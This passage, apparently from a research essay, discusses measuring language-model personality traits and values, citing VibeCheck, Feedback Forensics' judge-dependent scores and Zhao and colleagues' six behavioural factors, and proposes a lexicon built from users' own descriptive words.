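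Nobody appears to have tested the lexical hypothesis on language models. *VibeCheck* (2024) lists "vibes" that distinguish one set of answers from another, such as conciseness and humour, but a language model produced the list. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures similar qualities, and its results depend heavily on which model does the scoring. For example, one OpenAI model's score for casual language, relative to GPT-4o, was 0.03 when Gemini did the scoring and 0.63 when Claude did.

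Zhao and colleagues started with records of what agents did and wrote, rather than with trait words. They obtained six factors from 80 models and named them planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. Talkative sounds like the verbosity users mention, and deliberate may be close to caution, but no factor is obviously about pushing back. A lexicon of users' words could show whether people overlook planning or the records omit something people notice.

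Such a lexicon would probably contain more traits than values, because traits are easier to observe. Researchers could make values easier to judge by showing raters each model's answers to questions like those used by Zhang and colleagues, where favouring one value means giving up some of another.
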